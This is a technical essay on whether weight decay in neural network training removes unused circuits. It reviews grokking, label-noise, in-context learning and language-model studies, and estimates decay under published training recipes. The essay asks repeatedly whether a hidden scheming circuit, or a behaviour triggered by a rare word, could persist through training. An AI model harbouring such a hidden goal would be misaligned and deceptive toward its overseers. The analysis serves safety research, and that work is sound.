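If the two trends cross, there should be a critical dataset size below which decay favours memorizing. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they learned the rule, then continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, the networks went back to memorizing. Their training accuracy stayed perfect while their accuracy on all other sums collapsed, often to nearly zero. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The end point did not depend on the strength of decay, and the curves for different decay coefficients almost coincided. Stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits in proportion, so it doesn't change which one is penalized less.

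One result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with the efficiency account. On addition modulo 53, their networks never generalized with a decay coefficient of 1 but did with 5. They suspected that the memorized solution was so small that only aggressive decay could favor the general solution over it. If the efficiency account is right, it is more likely that the runs with weaker decay were too short and those networks would eventually have generalized.

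Ungrokking shows that weight decay does not always favour good solutions. In these runs, decay removed a correct, general rule because a small table of answers needed less weight. If an honest circuit needed more weight than a scheming one with the same training outputs, decay would favour the scheming one.

Networks did not ungrok when enough sums were left in training. They kept answering the missing sums at every strength of weight decay in the experiment. Training no longer exercised that ability, but the circuit behind it was still needed for the remaining sums, much as the schemer imagined earlier still needs its planning circuits for everyday tasks.

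Near the critical dataset size, a network's output can depend on both circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least 6 ended up with middling accuracy on new sums, a result the researchers call semi-grokking. Many others stalled there for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. One network, trained on 1,532 sums, stayed near 55% accuracy for about 10 million epochs. Then its weight norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because gradient descent had produced a more efficient version of the rule. At the paper's standard settings, 10 million epochs is 10,000 decay timescales. A less efficient circuit can evidently survive any practical amount of decay if the gradient supports it and no more efficient circuit has formed.

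A network's accuracy on new sums also depends on its history. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 training sums, while networks that already had the rule kept about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. In a related comparison, networks that started with the rule reached a lower training loss in every run than networks that started from random weights, so the randomly started networks had not found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. These results also give some support to the worry that a scheming circuit could survive just by forming first.

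### Generalization without weight decay

The largest gap in the efficiency account, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that some networks grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues saw this in their original experiments, and Thilak and colleagues studied it in 2022. Grokking tends to be slower and harder to produce without weight decay.

One possible explanation is Varma and colleagues' guess that gradient descent is itself mildly biased toward efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of decay. Another is "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that Thilak and colleagues suggested may act as a regularizer. Nanda and colleagues saw slingshots in their two-layer networks and could produce them in a one-layer network by computing the loss at lower numerical precision. But many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so slingshots are at most a substitute for decay.

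More recent work suggests that the gradient by itself also matters a lot. In *NeuralGrok*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a small helper network to reweight each gradient before the main network used it. They trained the helper on about 2% of the training data, which they withheld from the main network. On subtraction modulo 97, the number of steps needed to reach 95% test accuracy fell from 4,330 to 1,467, with the decay coefficient at 0.001 in both cases. They also cite researchers who dispute that falling weight norm explains the switch to generalization.

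Different weight penalties can have different effects. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty, no run grokked at any of the three strengths they tried, though moderate dropout did produce grokking. They suspect that L1 pushes the network to use few neurons, while the rule needs many. The same circuit can incur a small penalty under one regularizer and a large one under another, so a circuit is "efficient" only relative to a specific penalty.

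A network can also learn a rule without shedding the answers it memorized. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 97 with some of the answers deliberately wrong. Without an explicit regularizer, the networks could still learn the rule almost perfectly, but they also kept the wrong answers they had memorized.

### Wrong labels and very strong decay

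A network that reproduces wrong training labels must have memorized them, because no rule can produce them. In the main example from Doshi and colleagues, 35% of the training answers were random. Without weight decay, the network scored close to 100% on these, on the correct training answers and on new sums. Some of its neurons had weights that rose and fell in regular waves and implemented the rule, while the rest had irregular weights. Deleting neurons one by one, starting with the most irregular, made the network lose only the wrong answers it had memorized, whereas starting with the most regular made it lose the rule.

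With a decay coefficient of 15, the irregular neurons almost disappeared. Training accuracy dropped to about 65%, because the network now gave the true answers to the mislabelled sums. No other circuit had begun reproducing the wrong labels. Decay had removed computation that was reducing the training loss, presumably because storing an arbitrary answer took more weight than the reduction in loss could maintain against decay. This required extreme settings. With a learning rate of 0.01, the decay timescale was under 7 steps in a 2,000-step run.

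At a coefficient of 20, decay destroyed the rule as well. The network first reached 100% on new sums, then fell to chance on all sums as its weights shrank toward zero. At that strength, even a perfectly consistent gradient can sustain a weight of only about 0.05. Doshi and colleagues saw this collapse only with adaptive optimizers such as AdamW and with activation functions that are flat near zero, such as squaring. With these functions, shrinking the weights also shrinks the gradients that would restore them.

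Zhou and colleagues had trouble at much smaller coefficients. At 0.001, their networks generalized, but test accuracy then kept swinging between nearly 100% and under 5%. At 0.01, the networks learned nothing. Both problems may have arisen because an L2 penalty applied through Adam has a strong effect even when its coefficient is small. Rescaling every gradient to a fixed length largely removed the swings. The coefficient alone is a poor measure of how strong the pressure is, and developers who raise it to remove surplus circuits risk losing useful ones too.

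A network can also stop showing a behaviour without losing the circuit for it. Doshi and colleagues replaced weight decay with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output by an adjustable amount. The network again learned to ignore wrong labels, but this time the irregular neurons remained, and the normalization layer had turned down their output. It would be impossible to tell from the network's answers alone whether these neurons had been removed or turned down.

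Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used more label noise and a smaller decay coefficient of 0.1. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the labels wrong. At that noise level, the networks answered new sums poorly. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the networks answered new sums almost perfectly, which showed that they had learned the rule but the memorized noise had masked it. Neither the rule nor the memorized noise disappeared over 200,000 training steps, or 20 decay timescales, because each accounted for part of the training labels.

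Liu and Lu also tried deleting whole neurons, as Doshi and colleagues had done, but this recovered much less of the rule than filtering did. The same neurons encoded both the rule and the memorized noise. Doshi and colleagues may have found a cleaner separation because they used a different activation function and amount of noise. With stronger weight decay, Liu and Lu's networks had to be wider to fit all the wrong labels, so decay did restrict memorization. But when two computations share weights and both reduce the training loss, decay can't remove one without affecting the other.

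### In-context learning that fades

All of these experiments used arithmetic, but a related result comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled images and a ninth for the model to label. The model could copy the label of a matching character earlier in the sequence. It could also recall the label from its weights, because each character had the same label throughout training. To see which strategy a model used, they tested it on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works.

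Without a norm penalty, copying emerged and then slowly faded over tens of millions of steps, while recall grew and the training loss kept falling. With an L2 penalty, copying persisted for as long as the experiment ran, and recall faded instead. Singh and colleagues infer that the copying circuit has the smaller norm, as Varma and colleagues also suggest. Even with the penalty, copying faded when the penalty strength exceeded 0.0001, and recall did not develop either.

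Of these experiments, this one most resembles a choice between an honest circuit and a scheming one. The two strategies gave the same answers in training but different answers outside it, and the norm penalty determined which one the network kept. The penalty favoured copying because copying had a smaller norm, but nobody knows whether an honest circuit would have a smaller norm than a scheming one.

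The effect also depended on which weights the penalty covered. When Singh and colleagues applied decay only to the attention layers, copying still faded. Decay on the other main layers, or on the part of the network that processes the images, reduced the fading, probably because recalled labels are stored there. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyses a simplified model in which a penalty can instead cause fading. Copying never fades in this model without regularization, but it can fade if an L2 penalty falls on the attention weights and the network has memorized enough of its data. The two results are compatible because a penalty on the weights of one strategy favours the other. Developers would therefore need to know where a circuit is before they could target it this way.

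Recall wins when there is no penalty, which needs a separate explanation because both strategies can solve the task. Singh and colleagues suggested that copying has a slightly higher loss because attention never matches two images exactly. A follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), supports this. When the matching image in the prompt was identical to the one the model had to label, copying persisted, both in a small two-layer network and in a larger one like those of 2023. Over a long enough run, a small difference in loss can determine which circuit survives, even without a regularizer.

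The follow-up also traced what happened to the copying circuit in the two-layer network. The strategy that replaced copying was a hybrid in which the network used its stored pairings to choose among the labels in the prompt. Both strategies used nearly the same second layer. When the researchers put the final second layer and output weights into earlier versions of the network, those versions still copied and otherwise behaved much as they had before. Only the first layer had changed its function, so about half of the copying circuit was still in use after the copying strategy had disappeared from the network's behaviour.

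This made copying easy to relearn. On data that only copying could solve, a network that started from random weights got stuck for a long time, but one that started with the final second-layer and output weights learned quickly. When these weights came from a network trained only on data that rewarded the hybrid, they helped if the researchers took them after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences, but later versions no longer helped, probably because the weights had become too specialized.

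## Effects of weight decay measured in language models

In a full-sized language model, researchers can rarely follow a single circuit through training as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition, so they train several copies of the model with different decay coefficients and compare the results. Validation loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not train on, is the easiest result to compare. It would not change if the model lost a computation that ordinary text never triggers, so studies that also look inside the models are more informative about unused computation.

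### Loss after a single pass through the data

When each text appears only once in training, the decay coefficient can have very little effect on the loss. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 130 million parameters on 2.6 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The validation loss was 3.112 without decay, 3.100 at the usual coefficient of 0.1, 3.096 at 0.2 (the lowest), and 3.106 at 0.5. Changing one of Adam's averaging constants from 0.95 to 0.999 made about twice as much difference as varying the decay coefficient over this range. Repeat runs without decay agreed to two decimal places, so the small benefit of decay is probably real.

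At a coefficient of 0.5 and the peak learning rate, the decay timescale was under 700 steps in a run of 5,000, so a weight would have lost most of its original value unless gradient updates counteracted the decay. The nearly constant loss could mean that decay removed a lot of idle computation, or that there was little to remove.

The best weight decay coefficient depends on the length of training. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 124-million-parameter models on 1 to 16.8 billion tokens. A coefficient of 0.5 gave a lower loss than 0.1 at every length except the longest. A coefficient of zero was clearly worse than 0.1, and for most optimizers the gap widened as training got longer. Decay also greatly slowed the growth of the overall weight norm.

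*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no such benefit. Its standard language models, which had a billion parameters and were trained on 96 billion tokens in one pass, learned faster without decay. It is unclear why this result differs from the benchmark's, but the learning rate may be part of the reason, since it multiplies the decay coefficient.

*AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect. A billion-parameter model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 16.11 without weight decay and 14.66 with it, a difference of about 0.09 in loss. But the decay coefficient was only 0.000005. Under AdamW at the paper's learning rate, that would give a decay timescale of over 300 million steps, far too long to matter. The paper names Adam as the optimizer, so the decay was probably an L2 penalty, which under Adam should shrink idle weights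 much faster than AdamW's decay would.

### Repeated data and much stronger decay

Weight decay matters much more when a model sees the same text many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their models to 200 million tokens and tuned the decay coefficient, learning rate and number of passes together. The best coefficient was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for one with 300 million, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1, for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion. At the usual coefficient, the largest model did worse than the 600-million one because it overfitted, learning details of its training text that did not help with new text. With tuned decay, larger models always did better.

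Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this overfitting across hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. The simplest version of their formula for the loss that repetition adds is

added loss = *P* · *R* · *N*/*U*

where *R* is the number of passes after the first, *N* the number of parameters and *U* the number of different tokens in the data. The coefficient *P* measures how badly a given way of training overfits. Raising decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut *P* by about 70%. It also raised the loss in single-pass training at every compute budget, so strong decay was worthwhile only with enough repetition.

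Two studies of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked text, suggest that standard language models can benefit from stronger weight decay. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) includes standard models for comparison, which overfit despite a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 but made better use of the data at 0.3 and 0.5. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) attributes most of the reported advantage of diffusion models on repeated data to weak weight decay in the standard models.

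This is the best evidence from language models that decay can suppress computation that developers don't want. Memorizing a text reduces the loss each time the text recurs, so the gradient reinforces it, and strong decay apparently outweighs some of that reinforcement. Doshi and colleagues saw something similar when extreme decay made a small network unlearn the wrong labels it had memorized. However, the language models had strong decay from the beginning, so their lower overfitting doesn't show whether memorization formed and then faded or never formed. The computation that stores memorized text is also used during training, unlike a dormant branch.

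### Decay as control of the step size

Single-pass training leaves little overfitting for weight decay to prevent. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argued that decay instead helps by changing how fast the model learns. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for 50,000 steps. Decay coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3 gave a lower final loss than no decay, but even without decay the model predicted new text about as well as its training text.

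Their explanation uses the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. Decay raises this rate by keeping the weights small. A higher rate moves the model away from its random starting point sooner but also adds noise, so for much of training the loss is higher with decay than without it. As developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training, the noise fades and the loss with decay falls below the loss without it.

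To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues turned off weight decay and adjusted the learning rate throughout training to match the effective learning rate of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided when numbers were stored in full precision. But in bfloat16, a shorter number format that is standard for language models, the matched runs without decay broke down partway through. In separate bfloat16 runs at a higher learning rate, training without decay failed for all three random seeds, while decay kept training stable.

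The matched run shows that the benefit for the loss can be explained without the removal of surplus computation. It does not show that idle weights survive decay, because the loss would be the same if they didn't. In a run without decay, the useful weights grow while an idle weight with no gradient does not change. If a normalization layer follows, the idle weight's effect depends only on its size relative to the rest of the block, which falls roughly as it would under decay. Without such a layer, the idle weight keeps its original effect. Turning off decay may therefore preserve some idle circuits but still weaken others.

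D'Angelo and colleagues concluded that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". Later work contradicts this for language models trained on repeated data. The optimization account has held up better for single-pass training, and the experiments by Kosson and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, also support it. But it explains only the loss during pretraining, and models with similar losses can differ in other ways.

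### Models that learn more from fine-tuning

One such difference appears after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 designs, with up to 4 billion parameters, at various decay coefficients and on either 20 or 140 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks: six that require written-out reasoning, five that test language understanding and common sense, and one that trains the model to give less harmful answers.

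For each model, the table shows which of the tested coefficients gave the lowest validation loss after pretraining and which gave the best performance on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
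| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the longer training run, the pretraining loss was 2.609 at a coefficient of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. But after fine-tuning, both models with stronger decay did noticeably better than the 0.1 model, so choosing the coefficient by pretraining loss alone would have selected the model that performed worst after fine-tuning.

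The best coefficients for pretraining loss at 20 tokens per parameter seem inconsistent with the results of Lovelace and colleagues, who found that going above 0.1 raised the loss in single-pass training. The two groups may have used different learning rates or numbers of steps, either of which would change the effect of a given coefficient. But in both Han and colleagues' experiments and the optimizer benchmark, longer training favoured weaker decay. Kim and colleagues note that developers now train some models on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter. If the best coefficient keeps falling up to that ratio, developers who tune decay for loss will choose a small one, whatever its effect on unused circuits.

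Strong decay may improve fine-tuning simply because it leaves smaller weights, which the same fine-tuning step changes by a larger proportion. Han and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they varied the learning rate, batch size and decay used in fine-tuning, so step size is probably not the whole explanation. Strong decay could also clear away surplus computation and make room for new skills, but they did not test whether any particular computation had disappeared.

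A model that learns more readily could pose a higher or lower risk of scheming. Safety training might change an unwanted goal more easily, but later training might also instil one more easily. Han and colleagues' summary of the work, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), leaves open whether the benefit extends to much larger models or to models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

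### Attention matrices with fewer directions

The clearest theory of how weight decay affects a model's internals concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Each head has two pairs of matrices that multiply each other, the query and key matrices and the value and output matrices. The second pair determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The earlier argument about multiplied weights applies to both pairs, so decay should favour products that are low rank, meaning they have few strong directions.

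Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, worked out a simple case in which two multiplied matrices learn a linear task under an L2 penalty of strength λ. Suppose that fitting the data exactly would require a direction of strength *s*. At the stable solution, the product contains that direction at strength

*s* − λ if *s* is greater than λ, and 0 otherwise

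For example, if the task has directions of strength 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, a penalty of 0.5 reduces the strongest three to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and eliminates the other two. If a single matrix replaced the pair, the same penalty would divide all five strengths by 1.5 and eliminate none. In the first case, decay removes two directions that would have helped with the task, but not enough to offset the penalty.

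Kobayashi and colleagues also proved that this pressure begins long before training converges. Under idealized gradient descent with an L2 penalty, the penalty on the two matrices approaches the corresponding penalty on their product exponentially fast. They showed a similar result for AdamW, but only under simplifying assumptions. This limitation is important because AdamW can maintain a weight whose gradient is small but consistent, so it may not impose a sharp cutoff based on usefulness.

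They then trained 125-million-parameter language models on 10 billion tokens and varied the decay on attention separately. They measured rank as the share of directions, counted from the strongest, needed to reach 95% of the total strength. Stronger decay reduced this share substantially but barely changed perplexity. With decay on the other main layers fixed at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 with an attention decay coefficient of 0, 11.67 with 0.1, and 11.70 with 0.25. The lost directions apparently contributed little to the model's predictions, as one would expect if they were surplus.

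The effect is weaker in the larger models that Han and colleagues examined, where the default weight decay evidently doesn't compress attention much. Their OLMo-2 models with a billion parameters had nearly full-rank attention matrices at the usual coefficient of 0.1. At 1.0, the rank of the query-key product fell by about half, while the value-output product stayed close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product barely changed at coefficients up to 1.0, then collapsed at higher ones, along with performance.

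A fall in measured rank also need not mean that the model lost anything it had learned. Random gradients spread small amounts of strength over many directions, and stronger decay lowers this noise floor. Under the earlier formula, the floor falls by a factor of about three when the decay coefficient rises tenfold. In simulations for *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026), weights that received a random gradient at every step settled within about 2% of the floor given by that formula. Part of the drop in rank could therefore be a reduction in noise. To test this, researchers would have to identify the directions that disappear under strong decay and examine what they do in a model trained with weaker decay.

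Different parts of a model also respond differently to weight decay. In experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues, the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, benefited more from strong decay than attention did. With attention decay at 0.1, raising the feed-forward coefficient from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52. He and colleagues likewise got lower perplexity by giving weaker decay to query and key matrices and stronger decay to feed-forward ones. If developers tuned decay this way, a surplus circuit in attention would face less pressure than one in the feed-forward layers, regardless of which circuit is more dangerous.

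### Clearer representations and less overfitting

Han and colleagues also trained linear probes on their models' activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that sorts texts into categories using a weighted sum of the activations. These probes learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and to recognize the topic of news articles. Stronger weight decay in pretraining generally made them more accurate in every layer. The models represented the same kind of information in a way that was easier to extract, and the result does not suggest that any computation was removed. Easier extraction may help people who monitor models with probes, but sentiment and topic are much easier to detect than a concealed goal.

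Han and colleagues' measurements of overfitting are closer to evidence of removal. For the billion-parameter OLMo-2 models at 20 tokens per parameter, they compared each finished model's loss on its training text with its loss on new text. The gap narrowed steadily as weight decay increased, so the models with stronger decay retained less information specific to their training data. D'Angelo and colleagues had found almost no gap in their smaller models, but the two findings are compatible if the gap is small and Han and colleagues could measure it more precisely.

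In single-pass training, what a model retains about one particular text is a fairly good proxy for unused computation, because the model never sees that text again and only gradients from similar texts can maintain the memory. The narrower gap could mean that such memories faded, although strong decay may also have made them weaker to begin with. Experiments that track individual benchmark questions can distinguish these explanations better than an average over the whole training set.

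### Attention sinks and a missing experiment

Attention sinks are one of the few specific mechanisms that researchers have measured at several weight decay coefficients. A head's attention has to add up to 100%, so a head with nothing useful to look up must still attend to something. In many models, such heads put most of their attention on the first token, called the sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks form even without weight decay, and that more heads develop them as decay increases, until the decay is strong enough to disrupt training.

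The heads were still there, but more of them contributed little, at least on some inputs, so decay does not seem to have removed idle heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that many sink heads do little for specific tasks, but also that removing the first token can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on it. Sinks are therefore not simply waste, since a head can be nearly idle most of the time and still be part of an arrangement that training supports.

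No published study appears to track an identified, low-value circuit in a large language model while varying weight decay. Researchers could teach several copies of a model the same narrow skill, remove it from the training data, and continue training each copy with a different decay coefficient. They would need to match the effective learning rates, or they could mistake faster overwriting for the effect of weight decay. They would also need to check how quickly each copy relearned the skill, in case part of the circuit remained, as it did in the work of Singh and colleagues.

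## How much unused weights shrink at published training settings

Even without such an experiment, published training settings are enough to calculate how much of a weight remains if the gradient does nothing to maintain it. The gradient helps maintain most real weights to some extent, so this calculation gives a rough upper limit on how much decay alone can remove.

### Published recipes

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the most detailed recent training recipe. It covers two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The Muon optimizer trains most of the weight matrices, and AdamW trains the other parameters, including the embeddings (the vectors that stand for input tokens), the output layer and the normalization weights. Both optimizers use a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. The learning rate rises for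 2,000 steps, stays at its peak for most of the run, and falls to a tenth of the peak near the end.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* lists similar settings for two other Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

| Model | Training tokens | Peak learning rate | Final learning rate | Decay coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 0.00027 | 0.000027 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.1 |
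| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22 trillion | 0.00025 | 0.000025 | 0.1 |

Dividing the tokens by the largest batch size gives about 424,000 steps for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 350,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The true numbers are somewhat higher because both runs started with smaller batches.

A coefficient of 0.1 is close to standard, but the learning rate varies a lot between models, and how fast weights decay depends on the product of the two. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists peak learning rates for recent large models, from 0.00008 for Meta's Llama 3 to 0.00045 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. With a coefficient of 0.1, those rates would give decay timescales of 125,000 and 22,000 steps. Small research models often have much shorter timescales. The 1.2-billion-parameter models in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across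 LLM Training Stages* (2026) used a peak rate of 0.002, with a coefficient of 0.2 under AdamW and 0.1 under Muon, so their timescales were 2,500 and 5,000 steps.

Several leading laboratories do not disclose which optimizer they use. As of June 2026, Dereich and colleagues found no disclosure for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Claude 4, xAI's Grok models, Google's Gemini models up to Gemini 3, or Alibaba's Qwen2.5, although many other details of Qwen2.5 are public. Every developer that disclosed an optimizer used some version of Adam, AdamW or Muon. The other models may well use the same methods, but their weight decay strength is unknown, so the estimates below may not apply to them.

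Recipes also differ in which weights they exempt from decay. DeepSeek-V4 applies decay to its embeddings and normalization weights. Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), applies decay to normalization weights but exempts biases and scaling factors. It also uses a separate update rule without decay, apparently for a new group of memory parameters. Its vision encoder stays frozen until the learning rate starts to fall, so the encoder's weights do not decay before then. The experiments in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* exempt the embeddings and the output layer.

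Embeddings are among the few weights whose gradients are often exactly zero. A token's input vector gets no gradient from a batch that doesn't contain the token, unless the model reuses the same vector in its output layer. If a hidden behaviour depends on a rare trigger word, that word's vector might therefore stay at full size in a model that exempts embeddings from weight decay. The weights that respond to the vector would still be subject to decay.

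### AdamW weights as a moving average

One can see how long a weight retains what it has learned by rewriting the AdamW update, as Wang and Aitchison do. Let α be the learning rate times the decay coefficient, and *u* the normalized update. Then

new *w* = (1 − α) · *w* + α · (−*u*/λ)

This is the usual form of a moving average, which keeps most of the old value and mixes in a little of the new one.

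The average covers about one decay timescale, which changes whenever the learning rate does. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, work out how much each step then contributes to the final weights. The update at step *i* has a share of

αᵢ · (1 − αᵢ₊₁) · (1 − αᵢ₊₂) · … ≈ αᵢ · e^(−*S*ᵢ)

where *S*ᵢ is the cumulative decay after step *i*. The random weights that the model started with have a share of about e^(−*S*), where *S* is the cumulative decay over the whole run. All the shares add up to 1.

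The factor e^(−*S*ᵢ) is also the fraction of a weight that remains if it receives no gradient updates after step *i*, so decay shrinks useful and useless past updates at the same rate.

The moving average is only a way to break the final weights down into updates, since each update depends on the weights at the time. Updates can also make up a large share of the average and have little effect on the final weights, because updates in opposite directions cancel.

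### An illustrative pretraining run

Suppose a model trains under AdamW for 100,000 steps with a decay coefficient of 0.1, and the learning rate falls in a straight line from 0.0003 to zero. The timescale at the peak rate is about 33,000 steps. The average learning rate is half the peak, so the cumulative decay is

0.00015 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 1.5

A weight with no support from the start of training therefore keeps e^(−1.5), or about 22%, of its size. If the final weights are treated as a moving average, the starting weights contribute 22%, the first half of training 46%, and the second half 31%. The last fifth of training contributes only about 6%.

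Weights that become unused late in training shrink much less, because few steps remain and the learning rate is already low. In the last fifth of the run, the learning rate averages a tenth of its peak, and the cumulative decay is only 0.06. The table shows how much remains of a single weight, and of a signal that passes through three or six such weights in a row.

| Without support for | One weight | Three in a row | Six in a row |
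|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 22% | 1.1% | 0.01% |
| The second half | 69% | 32% | 11% |
| The last fifth | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| The last tenth | 98.5% | 96% | 91% |

Multiplying weights together greatly increases the shrinkage of a circuit that is idle throughout the run, but it can't compensate for the lost decay time if the circuit becomes idle late. The table assumes that all the weights in the chain are idle and that no normalization layer restores the signal. If only one weight is idle and the rest are in regular use, the first column applies.

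The learning-rate schedule can affect how much unused weights shrink as much as the weight decay coefficient does. If the learning rate stayed at its peak for the first 80,000 steps and then fell linearly to zero, cumulative decay would rise from 1.5 to 2.7. A weight unused throughout training would keep about 7% of its size, and one unused for the last fifth would keep 74% instead of 94%. A developer could make this change for reasons unrelated to unused circuits.

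These figures assume that idle weights get no gradient. If they get random gradients instead, the noise floor at the peak settings is about 0.039, but the learning rate falls during the run and the weights never fully settle. Summed over the whole schedule, the random updates produce typical noise of about 0.026. A weight that began at 0.02 would retain only about 0.0045 of its original value, so most of what is left would be noise.

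The earlier example circuit, spread over 10,000 weights of 0.02 each, is much better preserved. The strength of its original pattern falls from 2 to about 0.45, but the noise along that pattern is still only about 0.026.

If the same weights lose support only in the last fifth of training, each shrinks from 0.02 to about 0.019 and picks up noise of about 0.005. Noise therefore does little to remove circuits that lose support late in training, either.

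### Longer runs

The DeepSeek-V4 models had much more cumulative decay than this example because their learning rates stayed at the peak for most of training and they trained for several times as many steps. The technical report says only that the final decline in learning rate came near the end of training. If the decline took up the last fifth, cumulative decay was about 10.4 for the Flash model and 6.4 for the Pro model. A weight with no support from the start would keep about 0.003% of its size in Flash and 0.2% in Pro.

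Even weights that became unused late in training would have shrunk considerably. Under the same assumption, a weight idle for the last fifth of the run would keep about 28% of its size in the Flash model and 46% in the Pro model, compared with 94% in the illustrative run. A weight idle for only the last hundredth would lose about 1%. Whether decay has time to shrink an unused weight therefore depends on the schedule, and a circuit that forms halfway through a run like Flash's or Pro's could still lose most of its strength if it is truly idle.

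Few weights are likely to be that idle, though, partly because the batches are so large. By the earlier calculation, one useful batch in about 3,000 could maintain a weight of 0.02 under AdamW if the weight got no other gradients. The Pro model's largest batches had 94.4 million tokens, so a computation that helped only once in 3,000 batches, or about 280 billion tokens, could in principle persist. Noise from other batches would make this much harder in practice, and the calculation applies only to the weights that AdamW trains.

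DeepSeek also set ε, the constant in AdamW's divisor, to 10⁻²⁰ instead of the common 10⁻⁸, so almost any nonzero gradient can produce a normal-sized step. The shrinkage figures therefore apply only to weights in these models that are almost completely unused.

### How much decay gives the lowest loss

Developers who tune weight decay to minimize loss also indirectly choose how strongly it shrinks idle weights. Wang and Aitchison proposed that the best timescale for weight decay stays roughly constant when measured in passes through the dataset. They tested this on image classifiers and on a 124-million-parameter language model that trained for about four passes on a quarter, half or all of a text collection. More data means more steps per pass, so the best coefficient falls, and the total decay over a fixed number of passes stays the same.

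Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found a different pattern for language models that see each text once. They trained hundreds of models on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter and measured the timescale as a fraction of the whole run:

timescale as a fraction of the run = *B* / (η · λ · *D*)

Here *B* is the batch size, *D* is the total amount of training data, and η is the peak learning rate. The best fraction fell roughly as the inverse square root of tokens per parameter. The fitted exponent was about −0.52, and the fitted value at one token per parameter was about 1.0.

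At 20 tokens per parameter, this law gives a best timescale of about 21% of the run. Bergsma and colleagues decreased the learning rate linearly to zero, so cumulative decay would be about 2.4, and an idle weight would keep 9% of its size. At 200 tokens per parameter, the best timescale is about 6% of the run, and an idle weight would keep only 0.04%. At 1,000, the exponent gives about 3%, although they report 1% when describing the fit. With either value, an idle weight would shrink to almost nothing.

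The law helps explain the earlier finding that longer training works best with a smaller coefficient. If a developer trains the same model on four times as much data without changing the learning rate or batch size, the best coefficient falls by about half. But decay acts for four times as many steps, so total decay roughly doubles. A longer run can therefore shrink unused weights more, even with a smaller coefficient.

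Han and colleagues' results don't fit this law closely. When they increased the data for their OLMo-2 model sevenfold, the best of the coefficients they tried fell from 0.6 to 0.1. If nothing else changed, total decay would have stayed about the same, as Wang and Aitchison's rule suggests. Han and colleagues tested only a few coefficients, so this is weak evidence against the law, but it is a reason not to treat the exponent as settled.

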